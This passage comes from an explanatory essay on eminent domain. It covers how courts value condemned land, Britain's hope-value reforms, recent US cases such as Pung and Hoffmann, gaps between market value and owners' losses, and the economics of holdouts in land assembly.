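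The decline clearly counts against the prediction that New York would take far more property once the Supreme Court approved such takings. It is weaker evidence that public opinion caused the change. As Levine-Schnur and Wagner acknowledge, the city may already have finished most of its feasible renewal projects, or new historic districts may have ruled others out. Even if officials did respond to public anger, owners cannot enforce that restraint in court. The next mayor may want the land more, and a single family may not attract much public sympathy.

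Levine-Schnur and Wagner also tested whether the city's development takings had produced the promised growth. They compared jobs and businesses on the redeveloped parcels with those on similar land 200 to 400 metres away. They found no statistically detectable gain on the parcels or in the surrounding area. An earlier study they cite found no evidence that states with more such takings collected more tax, and some evidence that their tax revenue later grew more slowly.

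These results suggest that a city might lose little under stricter limits. But Levine-Schnur and Wagner measured employment and the number of businesses, and some of New York's projects were private housing, which could be valuable to its residents without adding many jobs on the site. The results also differ from those for urban renewal, where Collins and Shester found higher incomes and property values. The two studies cover different periods and types of city, and clearing land in a declining city in the 1950s may have achieved more than clearing it in modern New York.

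Simple comparisons between states can also mislead because a state may restrict takings when its economy is already doing well. Chen and Yeh (2016), in *Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality*, addressed this by using the random assignment of federal judges to takings cases. The judges' rulings set precedent for their region. Democratic judges from racial minorities were more likely to strike down takings, while Republican judges who had been federal prosecutors were more likely to uphold them. A region that happened to draw more of these former prosecutors would therefore get law more favorable to takings for reasons unrelated to its economy.

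*Expropriation, Inequality, and Growth* (Chen and Yeh, 2012), an earlier version of the research, estimated that decisions favouring physical takings raised economic growth by 0.2 percentage points but reduced home ownership among minorities. This is some of the best evidence that a broader power to take land can increase output, and it also supports Justice Thomas's argument about who loses. But physical takings include land for roads and other public works, which might account for most of the benefit, so the estimate cannot show how much growth a state gives up if it bans only transfers to private developers.

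## Highest and best use as the measure of what the owner is owed

An owner who cannot stop a taking can still dispute the compensation. American courts value land at its highest and best use, so a farmer whose field is suitable for housing may receive far more than the field is worth as farmland. But the owner normally receives nothing for the value that the government's project adds to the land, even in an economic-development taking, where creating that value is the reason for the taking.

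### How appraisers find a market price

Appraisers who value land for federal agencies follow the US Department of Justice's *Uniform Appraisal Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions*. These standards define market value as the cash price a property would in all probability have sold for after a reasonable time on the open market. The definition assumes that the buyer and seller both know the property reasonably well and that neither is forced to trade. Because condemnation forces the owner to give up the property, the appraiser must estimate what it would have brought in a voluntary sale.

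Appraisers normally value the property by comparing it with similar land nearby that sold recently. They confirm the details of each sale with somebody who knows the transaction, then adjust the prices for differences such as size, location and date. A recent voluntary sale of the same property can be the best evidence. If the property earns rent, an appraiser may also estimate what an investor would pay for that income.

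The award depends on the property's market value, not on what the owner paid for it. An owner who bought a $250,000 house for $100,000 from a desperate seller receives $250,000, and an owner who overpaid bears the loss. Market value is less exact than the figures suggest. Where few similar properties have sold recently, Justice Owen Roberts wrote in *United States v. Miller* (1943), it is at best "a guess by informed persons". It also leaves out some real losses, such as an owner's attachment to a home.

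### The four tests

A use must pass four tests to count as a property's highest and best use. ALI CLE puts the legal test first, while the federal standards start with the physical one, but the order does not affect the result. Suppose a city condemns an acre of land with an old warehouse on it:

1. **Legally permissible.** Zoning allows flats, shops or a hotel on the site, but not a factory. The factory is out unless the owner can show a reasonable probability that the rules would change.
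2. **Physically possible.** The ground is too soft for a tower, so only low buildings remain.
3. **Financially feasible.** A hotel would cost more to build than it could earn, which leaves flats and shops.
4. **Maximally productive.** A builder of flats would pay $800,000 for the land and a builder of shops $600,000. Flats are the highest and best use.

Federal courts generally presume that a property's existing use is its highest and best use, since owners tend to put land to profitable use, and anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. The Department of Justice cites a case in which a federal appeals court refused to value land as a hotel site because nobody had shown any demand for a hotel there. Preliminary talks with a hotel chain, a market study or sales of nearby land for hotels might have been enough.

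In this test, the "best" use is the one that brings the highest price. A marsh may protect a town from floods, but an appraiser can count that benefit only if private buyers would pay more for the land because of it. A finding that offices are a site's highest and best use therefore does not show that the public would be better off with offices there.

### Reasonable probability and the Lake of the Woods

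The leading case on future uses is *Olson v. United States* (1934). Lake of the Woods lies partly in Minnesota and partly in Canada, and dams on the Canadian side had turned it into a reservoir for power stations. Under a 1925 treaty, the United States had to acquire the right to flood the Minnesota shore up to a fixed level. The owners wanted payment for their land's value as part of the reservoir. They offered to prove that the stored water added generating capacity worth more than $1 million a year, and that power companies would have bought the flooding rights if the government had not.

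According to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the opinion, Olson claimed $16,563 for about 55 acres, or $300 an acre. Court-appointed commissioners awarded him $1,296.50. A jury that had to ignore the reservoir then awarded $490, less than $9 an acre.

The Supreme Court upheld the jury's figure. Justice Pierce Butler wrote that compensation must reflect the most profitable use for which land is suitable and likely to be needed "in the reasonably near future", to the extent that this prospect affects its market value. It must exclude any value that depends on possible events "not fairly shown to be reasonably probable". No private company could realistically have assembled the land for this reservoir. More than 775 people owned land on the American side and more than 700 on the Ontario side, some of the rest lay in about 40 Indian reservations, and neither country could condemn land in the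 other.

Butler contrasted the lake with the Mississippi islands in *Boom Co. v. Patterson* (1878), which were ideal for a boom, a floating barrier that catches logs. The owner or any buyer could have built the boom, so the Court let the owner claim the extra value.

Under these two cases, when a project needs many parcels, owners can claim part of the assembly gain only if somebody could plausibly have assembled the land without the government's project. But the government has less reason to use force if a private buyer could have assembled the land by agreement, so each owner can claim less as the case for compulsion gets stronger.

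### A farm that might become houses

Suppose a farm is worth $300,000 as farmland and would be worth $900,000 if the town rezoned it for housing. Rezoning would therefore add $600,000. With an even chance of success, a simple weighted average gives a price of $600,000. A real buyer would offer less, because an application costs money and takes time. If it costs $30,000 and takes two years, and the buyer wants a return of 10% a year on the money at risk, the price is:

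farmland value + (chance of rezoning × $600,000 ÷ 1.21) − $30,000

Dividing by 1.21 accounts for a 10% annual return over two years. The discount applies only to the possible gain, because the buyer can farm the land in the meantime.

| Chance of rezoning | Weighted average | Price after cost and delay | Likely award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $330,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 25% | $450,000 | $394,000 | $394,000 if the court accepts the evidence, otherwise $300,000 |
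| 50% | $600,000 | $518,000 | About $518,000 with good evidence |
| 80% | $780,000 | $667,000 | About $667,000 |
| Already rezoned | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

At a 5% chance, the possible gain is worth less than the cost of applying, so a sensible buyer pays only the farm price. According to the Appraisal Institute's *Tax Court Valuation Cases Put Highest and Best Use in the Spotlight* (2026), courts have generally not required odds above 50% for a use to be "reasonably probable." A court could therefore accept a 25% chance, but it could also exclude it. If it did, the farmer would lose $94,000 that a buyer would have paid.

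Under the federal standards, once a court accepts that rezoning is reasonably probable, appraisers are to value the land based on the chance of rezoning, not as if it had already been rezoned. Practice is not uniform. The standards also quote a Florida case in which the judge would have valued land as fully permitted if permits were reasonably probable. Under that approach, the farmer with an 80% chance of rezoning would get $900,000.

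The farmer needs evidence for any of these odds. Under the federal standards, an appraiser should interview zoning officials, study which nearby applications succeeded and failed, find out what the neighbours think, and check whether recent sale prices already reflect hopes of rezoning. An owner does not always need to have filed an application.

Courts exclude speculative uses because an owner could claim that almost any field might become a shopping centre. In a recent tax case that the Appraisal Institute describes, an appraiser valued vacant land at more than $25.8 million about a year after its purchase for roughly $715,000. He had treated it as an operating limestone business, although the owner had not applied for rezoning. The US Tax Court rejected the valuation. If courts accepted such figures in condemnation cases, taxpayers would pay for profits that the owner had little prospect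 of earning. But an unlikely gain can still have a market price, as a lottery ticket does. Under a strict rule against speculation, an owner who loses a small but real chance of a large gain receives nothing for it.

### Value that the project itself creates

The farm might also rise in price because of the government's plans. In *Miller*, a federal dam in northern California would flood a railway, so the government needed land for a new line. One likely route crossed brushland near the dam. After Congress authorised the project in August 1937, a settlement called Boomtown grew up there. Two of the owners were estate agents who hoped to develop the area. The government filed to condemn a strip for the railway in December 1938, and the owners wanted the land's full value on that date.

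The Supreme Court held that if land was probably within a project's scope when the government committed itself to the project, the owner is not paid for later increases in its value that the project causes.

Roberts gave two reasons for excluding a rise in price caused by the project. Compensation covers the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, and an owner whose land was always going to be taken never had the benefit of being next to the finished project. Counting the rise would also be circular, since speculators would be paying more only because they expected the government to pay more still. The federal standards also exclude falls in price caused by the project, so an owner does not lose money because news of it drove buyers away.

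British lawyers call a similar rule the *Pointe Gourde* principle, after a 1947 case about a Trinidad quarry that the Crown acquired in connection with an American naval base. According to the UK government's *Practice note 2/5*, the judges refused to compensate owners for any rise in value caused entirely by the project for which the land was acquired.

Identifying the scheme is the hard part. A Welsh public body took 225 acres of farmland beside the Severn Estuary for a nature reserve, to make up for environmental damage from a barrage. The owners wanted payment for the land's value to people who needed such a reserve. Estates Gazette's *Waters and others v Welsh Development Agency* recounts that the tribunal told valuers to ignore that need, and the owners' appeal failed. The House of Lords agreed in 2004, because the barrage and the reserve belonged to one scheme. But according to isurv's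 *Waters and Others v Welsh Development Agency*, it warned that courts should not press the principle too far and should be cautious when it produces a gross disparity in compensation. Parliament wrote the principle into statute in 2017, as Turney's *What is “the scheme”?* notes, but valuers must still identify the scheme.

### Should the owner share in the better use?

Under these rules, the owner receives the value of the best use the market foresaw, but not the value of the use that justified the taking. Suppose the town joins the farm to 20 others, builds roads and sewers, and creates a business park in which the farm's share is worth $1.5 million. If the farm had an even chance of being rezoned for housing, its owner still gets about $518,000.

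There is a good case for excluding the value a project adds to the land when the project is a public work. The owner still receives roughly what a buyer would have paid without the project. The public also pays for the roads and sewers, so if it owed the owner for the value they add, it would pay twice, and some useful projects might become too expensive.

The rule is harder to defend when the land goes to a private developer. In a voluntary deal, 21 farmers would probably have bargained for some of the extra $982,000 per farm. Under condemnation they get none of it, and the gain goes to the developer instead of the taxpayers unless the town charges the developer the full price. At Poletown, Detroit planned to charge General Motors only a small fraction of what the site would cost the city. The rule also makes condemnation cheaper than purchase for anyone who can persuade a city to condemn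 the land.

Under *Miller*, two farmers with identical fields can also receive very different amounts because of where an official drew the project's original boundary. An owner just outside it keeps whatever value the project adds to his land. If the government later enlarges the project and takes that land, it must pay the higher price.

### Britain's dispute over hope value

In Britain, "hope value" is the part of a land price that reflects possible future planning permission. With the farm example converted to pounds, an even chance of permission adds £218,000 of hope value to a £300,000 farm. British owners could traditionally claim hope value, as American owners can.

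The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 allows exceptions. The UK government's *Compulsory purchase compensation* explains that a public authority can ask for a direction that removes hope value when it submits a compulsory purchase order. The scheme must include affordable or social housing, health services or education, and the authority must show a compelling public interest. Valuers then assume that nobody would ever get new planning permission for the land, so the farmer receives £300,000. If the authority has not delivered its scheme within ten years, the former owner can apply for the withheld hope value. The power took effect in April 2024 but had been "little used" by September 2025, according to LLG's *Disapplying Hope Value in CPOs* (2025).

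The *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025* extended the power to affordable-housing schemes that local authorities carry out for parish, town and community councils. It also now allows authorities to confirm their own orders that exclude hope value if nobody objects. Both changes were in force in England by 18 February 2026.

The policy has more support among councils than among landowners. The UK government's *Compulsory Purchase Process and Compensation Reforms* (2025) reports 160 responses to a consultation on these changes. On the extension to parish schemes, 22 local authorities were in favour and none against, while developers and landowners opposed it by nine to five and members of the public by 14 to 13. The government reported 61% support overall, excluding the 56 respondents who gave no clear answer.

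Supporters argued that expensive land prevents councils from building affordable homes, and that disputes over hope value deter them from trying. Gupta and Munn (2022) had already argued that tribunal decisions did not support the claim about disputes. Some opponents said that land is a small part of the cost of housing and that owners would become less willing to offer sites. Others feared that a council could refuse an owner permission to build and then buy the land cheaply. The housing ministry's *Coverage on compulsory purchase reforms* (MHCLG, 2025) responded to claims that the reforms targeted farmers by saying that authorities can use compulsory purchase only after negotiations fail and where the public interest is compelling.

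The hardest objection to answer came up in a House of Lords debate, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill*. Lord Roborough endorsed another peer's remark that hope value "is actually market value" and added that other government departments accept this when they value land for inheritance tax. The state could therefore tax an heir on a farm valued at £518,000 and then take the farm for £300,000.

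Removing hope value goes further than the *Pointe Gourde* principle, which excludes only value that the scheme creates. Someone who bought the farm for £518,000 last year would lose £218,000. Supporters can reply that the community creates hope value by granting permission and building infrastructure, so it should be able to reclaim some of that value for social housing. That is a reasonable argument for taxing everyone who gains from planning permission, but a weaker one for charging only the owners whose fields a council happens to choose. Pufendorf similarly objected to one household bearing a cost that the whole town should share. In China, villagers have faced a broader version of this problem, because the state has based their compensation on the land's agricultural value.

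### A tax sale in Michigan

In *Pung v. Isabella County* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a government that takes a home must always pay fair market value. The Michigan county had foreclosed on the Pung family's house over a property-tax debt of $2,241.93. It had assessed the house at $194,400 but sold it at auction for $76,008. The county kept all the money until a federal court ordered it to return the $73,766.07 left after the debt. The family wanted compensation based on the house's market value.

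The Supreme Court held that the auction price was the right starting point, at least if the county had conducted the sale fairly in light of the country's history of tax sales. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that English and American governments had sold property for unpaid taxes for centuries and owed the owner only the surplus. An owner can usually avoid such a sale by borrowing against the house or selling it first.

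Alito also argued that the Pungs' rule could make the government lose money by trying to collect a tax. If an owner owes $20,000 in taxes on a $100,000 house that sells for $60,000 at auction, the government returns $40,000 under the traditional rule. Under the Pungs' rule, it would owe the owner $80,000, which is $20,000 more than the sale brought in.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that an auction surplus can be just compensation but doubted that it was here. He wrote that the Pungs had never owed the tax, and that an assessor had wrongly denied them an exemption, lost before a tax tribunal and then imposed the same charge again. He tentatively thought that the history of tax sales could not justify paying them about $118,000 less than the assessed value. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which may consider whether the procedure was unfair, provided the Pungs properly raised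 that argument there.

The decision does not lower the usual payment for land that a government condemns for a road or a redevelopment. Alito called fair market value the "default measure" in eminent-domain cases, though he said courts can depart from it when market value is too hard to find or would be manifestly unjust. His main reason for accepting the auction price also does not apply to condemnation, since a homeowner in the path of a road cannot keep the house by paying a bill. The two measures can produce very different payments. Nearly 18 months after the auction, the buyer resold the Pungs' house on the open market for $195,000, more than two and a half times the auction price.

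## What market value leaves out

An owner who fights a condemnation is usually unwilling to sell at market value. Market value leaves out subjective value, which is what the property is worth to its owner above the market price. It also leaves out any share of the gain from combining parcels, the owner's ties to the neighbours, the power to refuse a sale and the cost of a lawyer. The Supreme Court has admitted that market value does not fully compensate every owner.

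### The courts' admission

In June 1970 the United States began condemning land along the Delaware River for a public recreation project. A Lutheran synod ran three non-profit summer camps there. The government offered $485,400. The synod wanted about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere. That cost was so high because new camps would have to meet regulations that did not apply to the old ones. A jury later put the market value of the camps at $740,000.

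In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the synod could claim only market value. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that compensation should in principle leave owners as well off financially as if the government had taken nothing, but that the Court had not given this principle "its full and literal force". He acknowledged that market value "does not necessarily compensate for all values an owner may derive from his property".

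Marshall's main reason was that courts cannot easily measure what a property is worth to one particular owner. He also worried that the synod might take the money for new camps and never build them. These are good reasons not to pay $5.8 million, but they do not show that $740,000 fully compensated the synod.

The Court applied the same rule to a city in *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984). The federal government had taken a landfill from Duncanville, Texas, for flood control. A jury valued the landfill at $225,000 and put the reasonable cost of a substitute at about $723,600. The Court unanimously awarded the lower figure. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the proper standard "disregards subjective values which are only of significance to an individual owner".

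Duncanville's loss was smaller than the gap between those figures suggests. Its new landfill had more than three times the old one's remaining capacity and would last almost 29 years longer. The cost of a replacement can therefore overstate an owner's loss, just as the market price can understate it.

Marshall also quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in a 1949 case that losing the value that comes from a special attachment to property is "part of the burden of common citizenship". The government could condemn anyone's property, but only the people whose land it chooses bear this loss. Frankfurter's argument is easier to accept when the government takes land for a road that the owner can also use than when it takes land for a private hotel.

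### A taking that only looks profitable

Suppose a house has a market price of $200,000, but its owner would not willingly sell it for less than $260,000. The difference of $60,000 is her subjective value. A city wants to condemn the house at the market price for a new use, whose value is net of construction costs:

| | New use worth $300,000 | New use worth $240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain measured at the market price | $100,000 | $40,000 |
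| Owner's uncompensated loss | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Actual result for society | Gain of $40,000 | Loss of $20,000 |

If the new use is worth $300,000, the taking creates value, although the owner bears part of the cost. If the new use is worth $240,000, the taking still looks profitable at the market price but destroys $20,000 of value. The same error occurs whenever the new use is worth between $200,000 and $260,000. A better-use claim based on market prices can therefore be false even if every appraisal is accurate.

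A voluntary sale would avoid this mistake. A buyer who planned the $300,000 use could offer $270,000 and leave both sides better off, but one who planned the $240,000 use could not afford the owner's price. Her refusal to sell would therefore be useful evidence of how much she values the land, although the Cato Institute notes that judges might struggle to distinguish an owner who values it highly from one who is holding out for more money.

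In theory, the owner could also pay the city not to take her property. If the city expected to gain $40,000 from the taking and she expected to lose $60,000, a payment of $50,000 would leave both better off. *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (Munch 1976) shows that such payments would prevent wasteful takings if bargaining took no time or money. But she might not have the money, and a city that accepted such payments would have a reason to threaten people's homes.

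Munch also explains why market prices are especially misleading when a project needs many neighbouring parcels. The owners selling at any given time tend to be those who value their houses least. A buyer who wants ten houses scattered across a city can buy from these owners, but a buyer who wants all ten houses on one street also has to buy from people who had no plans to sell.

Munch argues that if the government pays only the average market price, it will tend to take too much land, as in the version of Guidacres where many owners valued their parcels above the state's price. The losses are likely to be high where owners value similar properties very differently, which is also where voluntary assembly works badly, so the risk of a wasteful taking can increase with the need for compulsion. But private buyers may assemble too little land, so Munch did not conclude that the market always does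 better.

### Homes, neighbours and the power to refuse

Pricing the house at $260,000 assumes that enough money could replace it. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin argued that some possessions are so closely bound up with a person that money cannot replace them. Insurance money can fully compensate a jeweller for a stolen wedding ring, but not someone who has worn the ring for 40 years. Radin treated a home as another leading example of such a possession.

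Radin considered whether the law might protect a family home from eminent domain with a property rule, or let the government take it only for a compelling reason and when no less intrusive option would do. She observed that American law had not developed such a general limit. One difficulty is that people can become attached to almost anything, and Radin thought some attachments were unhealthy and did not deserve protection. A workable rule might have to protect owner-occupied homes as a class. At Fort Trumbull, that rule would have covered Kelo's house but not the investment properties.

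Ties to a community are harder to compensate because no single owner holds them. In the summer-camp case, Marshall wrote that the synod did not hold its land as the public's trustee and so could not claim for the public's loss. The children who went to the camps had no claim of their own, and neither do people who worship at a condemned church or rely on a shop whose owner has to leave.

Even paying every owner's lowest acceptable price might not cover these losses. A woman who would have wanted $260,000 while her friends lived next door might accept $210,000 once their houses are empty. If the city waits until then to ask her price, that price won't include the damage the project has already done.

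The power to refuse is also valuable. According to an economics entry on FindLaw, an important reason to protect property with a property rule is that people can then refuse transactions that do not make them better off. In a voluntary sale for the $300,000 use, the owner might have bargained for half of the $40,000 gain and received $280,000. Condemnation at the market price pays her $80,000 less.

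Yet if the city forced her to sell for $280,000, she would still lose the choice of whether to sell. Garnett (2006), in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, argues that takings for private parties may cause harms of this kind that higher compensation does not remove. A family might resent losing its home to a developer even if it is paid generously. This objection is weaker for an investor who always meant to sell, since the investor cares mainly about the price.

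### Should the owner share in the gain?

In *Takings* (1985), the law professor Richard Epstein argued that owners should receive part of the gain that a taking creates, in addition to compensation for their loss. He thought the public-use requirement should ensure a fair division of that gain. When the government builds something that everyone uses, the owner shares in the benefit as a citizen, but a private company that gets the land may keep nearly all the gain unless the law makes it share. Epstein saw a partial solution in the 50% premium under New Hampshire's Mill Act.

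Epstein's proposal would bring condemnation closer to a voluntary sale, and it seems fairest where the government takes land for a private developer. But a court would have to know what the property is worth to its owner and what it will be worth to the developer. An owner who would accept $260,000 has a reason to tell the court she would refuse anything below $400,000, and the court cannot use recent sales of similar houses to disprove her claim.

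*An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang 2011) offers some support for this concern. In all 27 condemnations for which Chang estimated market value, the owner claimed more than the estimate. Both sides in a lawsuit have reason to exaggerate, so these claims do not show how strongly the owners felt about their property, but they do suggest that courts should not simply award whatever an owner asks.

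Paying for subjective value would also make public works more expensive. If a road requires 1,000 houses like the one in the example, the land costs $200 million at market prices and $260 million at prices the owners would accept. If the government pays only market prices, the owners bear the other $60 million instead of taxpayers, and officials can easily overlook that loss. The road is worth building only if it would be worth building with land at $260 million.

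A better argument for market value is that owners may exaggerate their losses. If the owners claimed $400 million and the court believed them, the government might abandon a road that would benefit everyone. Courts therefore have good reason to base payments on market value, at least until there is a reliable way for owners to name their own prices. But officials should not treat market value as proof that a new use is better, because they know it leaves out some of what the owners lose.

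### What owners actually receive

Owners do not always receive market value in practice. Munch studied three urban-renewal projects in Chicago for which the city acquired land between 1962 and 1970. She estimated each parcel's market value from private sales in similar parts of the city. On average, owners received 1.39 times that value, but the ratio rose with the value of the property. The owner of a $7,000 parcel received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 parcel received roughly market value, and the owner of a $40,000 parcel might receive two or three times market value.

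Munch attributed this pattern to the cost of going to court. An owner has to pay for a minimum amount of a lawyer's time, which may not be worthwhile if the house is cheap. The city could spread some of its costs over many similar parcels, and it had to use city lawyers and at least two appraisals in every case. It therefore tended to outspend owners of cheap property, but owners of expensive property could outspend it. Her figures are approximate because she had to estimate market values, but they suggest that the poorest owners may not have received even the compensation the law required.

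New York's payments were also inconsistent, but in a different way. Chang (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners had settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and fewer than 10% received roughly market value. Payments were often below 50% or above 150% of market value.

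Unlike Munch, Chang found no factor that explained which owners did well, and blamed the appraisal methods, which were inaccurate and prone to bias. The bias against cheap property in Chicago may therefore not be typical of other cities. Both studies are still evidence against the assumption that an owner who loses a $200,000 house will receive at least $200,000.

Garnett argues that scholars have nevertheless exaggerated the extent of undercompensation because they focus on what the Constitution requires. Officials may avoid property with high subjective value, as when Chicago rerouted freeways in the 1950s to avoid Catholic churches. They often have to pay relocation assistance as well as the price of the property. They may also agree to pay more than market value to avoid litigation, as in Garnett's example of land for a factory in Indiana.

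*United States v. Fuller*, a commentary on compensation law, lists moving expenses, legal fees, higher financing costs for a new home, and lost profits and goodwill among the costs that market value omits. Relocation assistance can cover some of them. In Volokh Conspiracy's *Takers May Minimize Undercompensation by Not Taking High-Value Properties*, Garnett agrees that market value often leaves owners undercompensated. Her examples depend partly on officials' choices. A large Catholic parish, for example, probably had more influence over a freeway's route than a few tenants would have had.

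### Bonuses for homes and family land

Several states responded to *Kelo* by raising compensation above market value. Michigan's 2006 constitutional amendment requires at least 125% of market value when the government takes someone's principal residence. An Indiana law from the same year requires 150% for an owner-occupied home and 125% for farmland in certain takings that transfer property to another private party. Missouri's 2006 law provides 125% for a homestead and 150% for property that one family has owned for at least 50 years.

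These bonuses avoid the problem of exaggeration because they do not depend on what owners say. They also discourage some wasteful takings. At 125%, the owner in the example would receive $250,000, still $10,000 too little, but a condemnor that had to cover its own costs would have no reason to take her house for the $240,000 use. At 150%, she would receive $300,000, or $40,000 more than she needed. That would leave the condemnor no gain from the $300,000 use and might prevent a worthwhile project.

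A fixed percentage bonus also gives more to people with expensive houses, as if they were more attached to them. A 25% bonus is worth $250,000 to the owner of a $1 million house and $20,000 to the owner of an $80,000 cottage, even if the cottage has been her home for much longer. Missouri's 50-year rule comes closer to addressing Radin's concern because it uses time as evidence of attachment. It would probably have covered a house like Wilhelmina Dery's lifelong home at Fort Trumbull, but it gives nothing extra to a family that has rented for just as long.

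Garnett warns that higher compensation may weaken political resistance to questionable projects. If most owners on a street are happy with 150% of market value, the few who want to stay may lose their allies. A bonus also does little to discourage a private company from seeking the land if taxpayers pay for it. At Poletown, a 25% bonus would have increased Detroit's costs without necessarily changing what General Motors was to pay for the land.

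### Legal fees and the North Dakota pipeline

An owner who disputes the price can win and still end up with less than market value. *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (Braaten, McNamara and Liles, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 property whose owner has to spend $20,000 to secure a $100,000 award. Some states require condemnors to pay the owner's legal fees, but the Supreme Court has not read the Fifth Amendment to require this.

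The brief comes from *Hoffmann v. WBI Energy Transmission*, a dispute over whether such state protections apply when a private company condemns land under the federal Natural Gas Act. In 2018 WBI wanted land for a pipeline, about 12 miles long, through McKenzie County, North Dakota. In AgWeb's *Lowballed by Eminent Domain, ND Farmers Appeal Landmark Case to Supreme Court*, Leonard Hoffmann, one of the landowners, says the company's offers were below market value.

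After three years of litigation, the two sides agreed on the value of the land but not on who should pay the owners' lawyers. McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court to Resolve Case Over Compensation Rules* (2026) reports that a federal trial court awarded the owners more than $383,000 in fees and expenses. The Natural Gas Act does not specify how to measure compensation, so the court applied North Dakota law, which treats legal fees as part of just compensation.

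A federal appeals court reversed this award in March 2025, reasoning that the company was using the federal government's power and therefore owed only what the government would owe under the Fifth Amendment. Four other federal appeals courts had applied state law in similar cases. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 29 June 2026 to resolve the disagreement and heard arguments on 9 November.

The owners argue that the Act lets a company sue to condemn land but does not give it all the government's privileges. Congress added the provision in 1947 because some states would not let interstate pipeline companies condemn land. Iowa already allowed it, so the owners ask why an Iowa judge who applied state compensation rules in 1946 should have stopped a year later. Their point is reasonable because the Act does not expressly replace those rules. But it does not expressly preserve them either, and a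 uniform federal rule would be simpler for a pipeline that crosses several states.

The federal government supports WBI. According to the owners' brief, it argues that state rules could impede pipelines that matter to the economy and national security, and that landowners would prolong disputes to increase their fees. The owners reply that most appeals courts had applied state law for decades and pipelines were still built, and that making companies pay fees would discourage unreasonable offers. Both incentives are plausible, and granting fees only when the final award clearly exceeded the company's offer could make each side less tempted to drag out a case.

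KSJB's *Supreme Court Hears Arguments in ND Landowners’ Dispute Over Pipeline Legal Fees* (2026) reports that North Dakota and 11 other states supported the owners, but several justices seemed sceptical. According to Reason's *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts told the owners' lawyer, "I don't understand why this isn't an easy case". Even Justice Clarence Thomas, who usually sympathises with property owners, questioned whether a federal power should come with state rules on compensation.

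The Court had not ruled by late November 2026. If it rules for WBI, owners across the country will lose state-law fee awards in condemnations under the Natural Gas Act. The reasoning could also prevent them from claiming other state benefits, such as Michigan's 125% payment for a home. Congress could restore these protections by amending the Act, and the appeals court said the owners' policy arguments were a matter for Congress.

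## Holdouts and the need for compulsion

Compensation at market value leaves many owners worse off, so a government needs a good reason to condemn land rather than buy it. The usual reason is that a project may need many parcels, and any owner can block it by refusing to sell. A holdout is an owner who refuses in order to capture more of the value gained by combining the parcels. The argument for taking land to put it to a better use therefore depends on how often holdouts stop worthwhile projects. If developers can usually avoid or overcome holdouts, a more productive use doesn't justify a taking, because the developer could have bought the land.

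### How a profitable sale can fail

Suppose ten neighbours each own a parcel worth 100 to them, and a developer has a project that would make the combined site worth 1,500 after construction costs. The parcels are worth 1,000 separately, so the assembly gain is 500. If the developer paid 125 for each parcel, every owner would gain 25 and he would keep 250.

Now suppose two of the owners each demand a premium of 300. The developer could afford one such demand, since he would pay 400 for that parcel and 900 for the other nine and still make 200. But the two premiums total 600, more than the assembly gain, so he gives up. Each of the two owners may have thought that no one else was asking for so much. All ten owners keep what they had, although a sale could have made every one of them better off.

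Hard bargaining causes a loss to society when it delays or ends a good project, but not every holdout does this. If only one owner had demanded 300, the project would have gone ahead and he would have taken a larger share of the gain. Kelly (2006), in *The Public Use Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, notes that a holdout of this kind mainly raises a question of who should get the money.

Failure is more likely when there are more owners. A gain of 500 allows an average premium of 50 for ten owners but only 5 for a hundred, and each of the hundred can still block the project.

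A project can also fail when no owner is bluffing, because the developer cannot tell what each parcel is worth to its owner. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, credit this result to the economist Steven Shavell. Suppose the developer offers a price that 95% of owners would honestly accept. The chance that all of them accept is about 60% with ten owners and 8% with 50. The developer could offer more to those who refuse, but once other owners learn that refusing brings a higher price, they will refuse too.

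The order of the sales also matters. If the developer has already bought nine parcels for 900, he can finish the project and have a site worth 1,500, or give up and resell the nine for 900, so he would pay up to 600 for the last parcel. If he has demolished the nine houses and could resell the land for only 300, he would pay up to 1,200, even though he would then have spent 2,100 on a site worth 1,500. A developer who anticipates this may decide not to buy any parcels.

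Every owner therefore wants to sell last. Miceli and Segerson show the result in a model with two owners. Suppose each parcel is worth 100 alone, the pair is worth 300, and each parcel that the developer buys late costs him 20 in delay. The model assumes that the owners capture the whole gain. Each owner then receives:

| | The other owner sells now | The other owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell now** | 150 | 100 |
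| **Wait** | 180 | 130 |

Each owner receives more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and receive 130 each, although each would have received 150 if both had sold immediately. The project still happens, but the delay wastes 40. Miceli and Segerson add that an owner gains nothing by waiting if the developer needs only one parcel, and conclude that a true holdout problem arises only in land assembly.

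### Telling a holdout from an owner who wants to stay

Suppose nine of the ten owners agree to sell for 100 each and the tenth demands 700. Her demand doesn't show whether a forced sale would create or destroy value. If her parcel is worth only 100 to her, she is holding out, and a forced sale would create 500 of value. If 700 is the lowest price she would willingly accept, the ten parcels are worth 1,600 to their owners, and a forced sale would destroy 100 of value.

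As at Guidacres, an outsider cannot tell which case is true from the neighbours' prices or from her own word. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (Winn, McCarter and DeSantis, 2018) describes a developer who needs 20 parcels for a hotel and has 19 offers accepted. The last owner grew up in his house and won't sell. He may be attached to the place, or he may be holding out for a higher price because he knows he is the last owner, or both.

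Kelly observes that people tend to use "holdout" for every owner who refuses to sell, because each refusal blocks the project. The hardest question is whether an owner wants a higher price or would rather keep the property, and calling every such owner a holdout assumes the first. If Justice O'Connor was right that the *Kelo* owners did not want more money, the holdout problem cannot justify taking their homes, because the city was overriding people who preferred their houses to the money, rather than breaking a deadlock over how to divide a gain.

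### Merrill's case for compulsion

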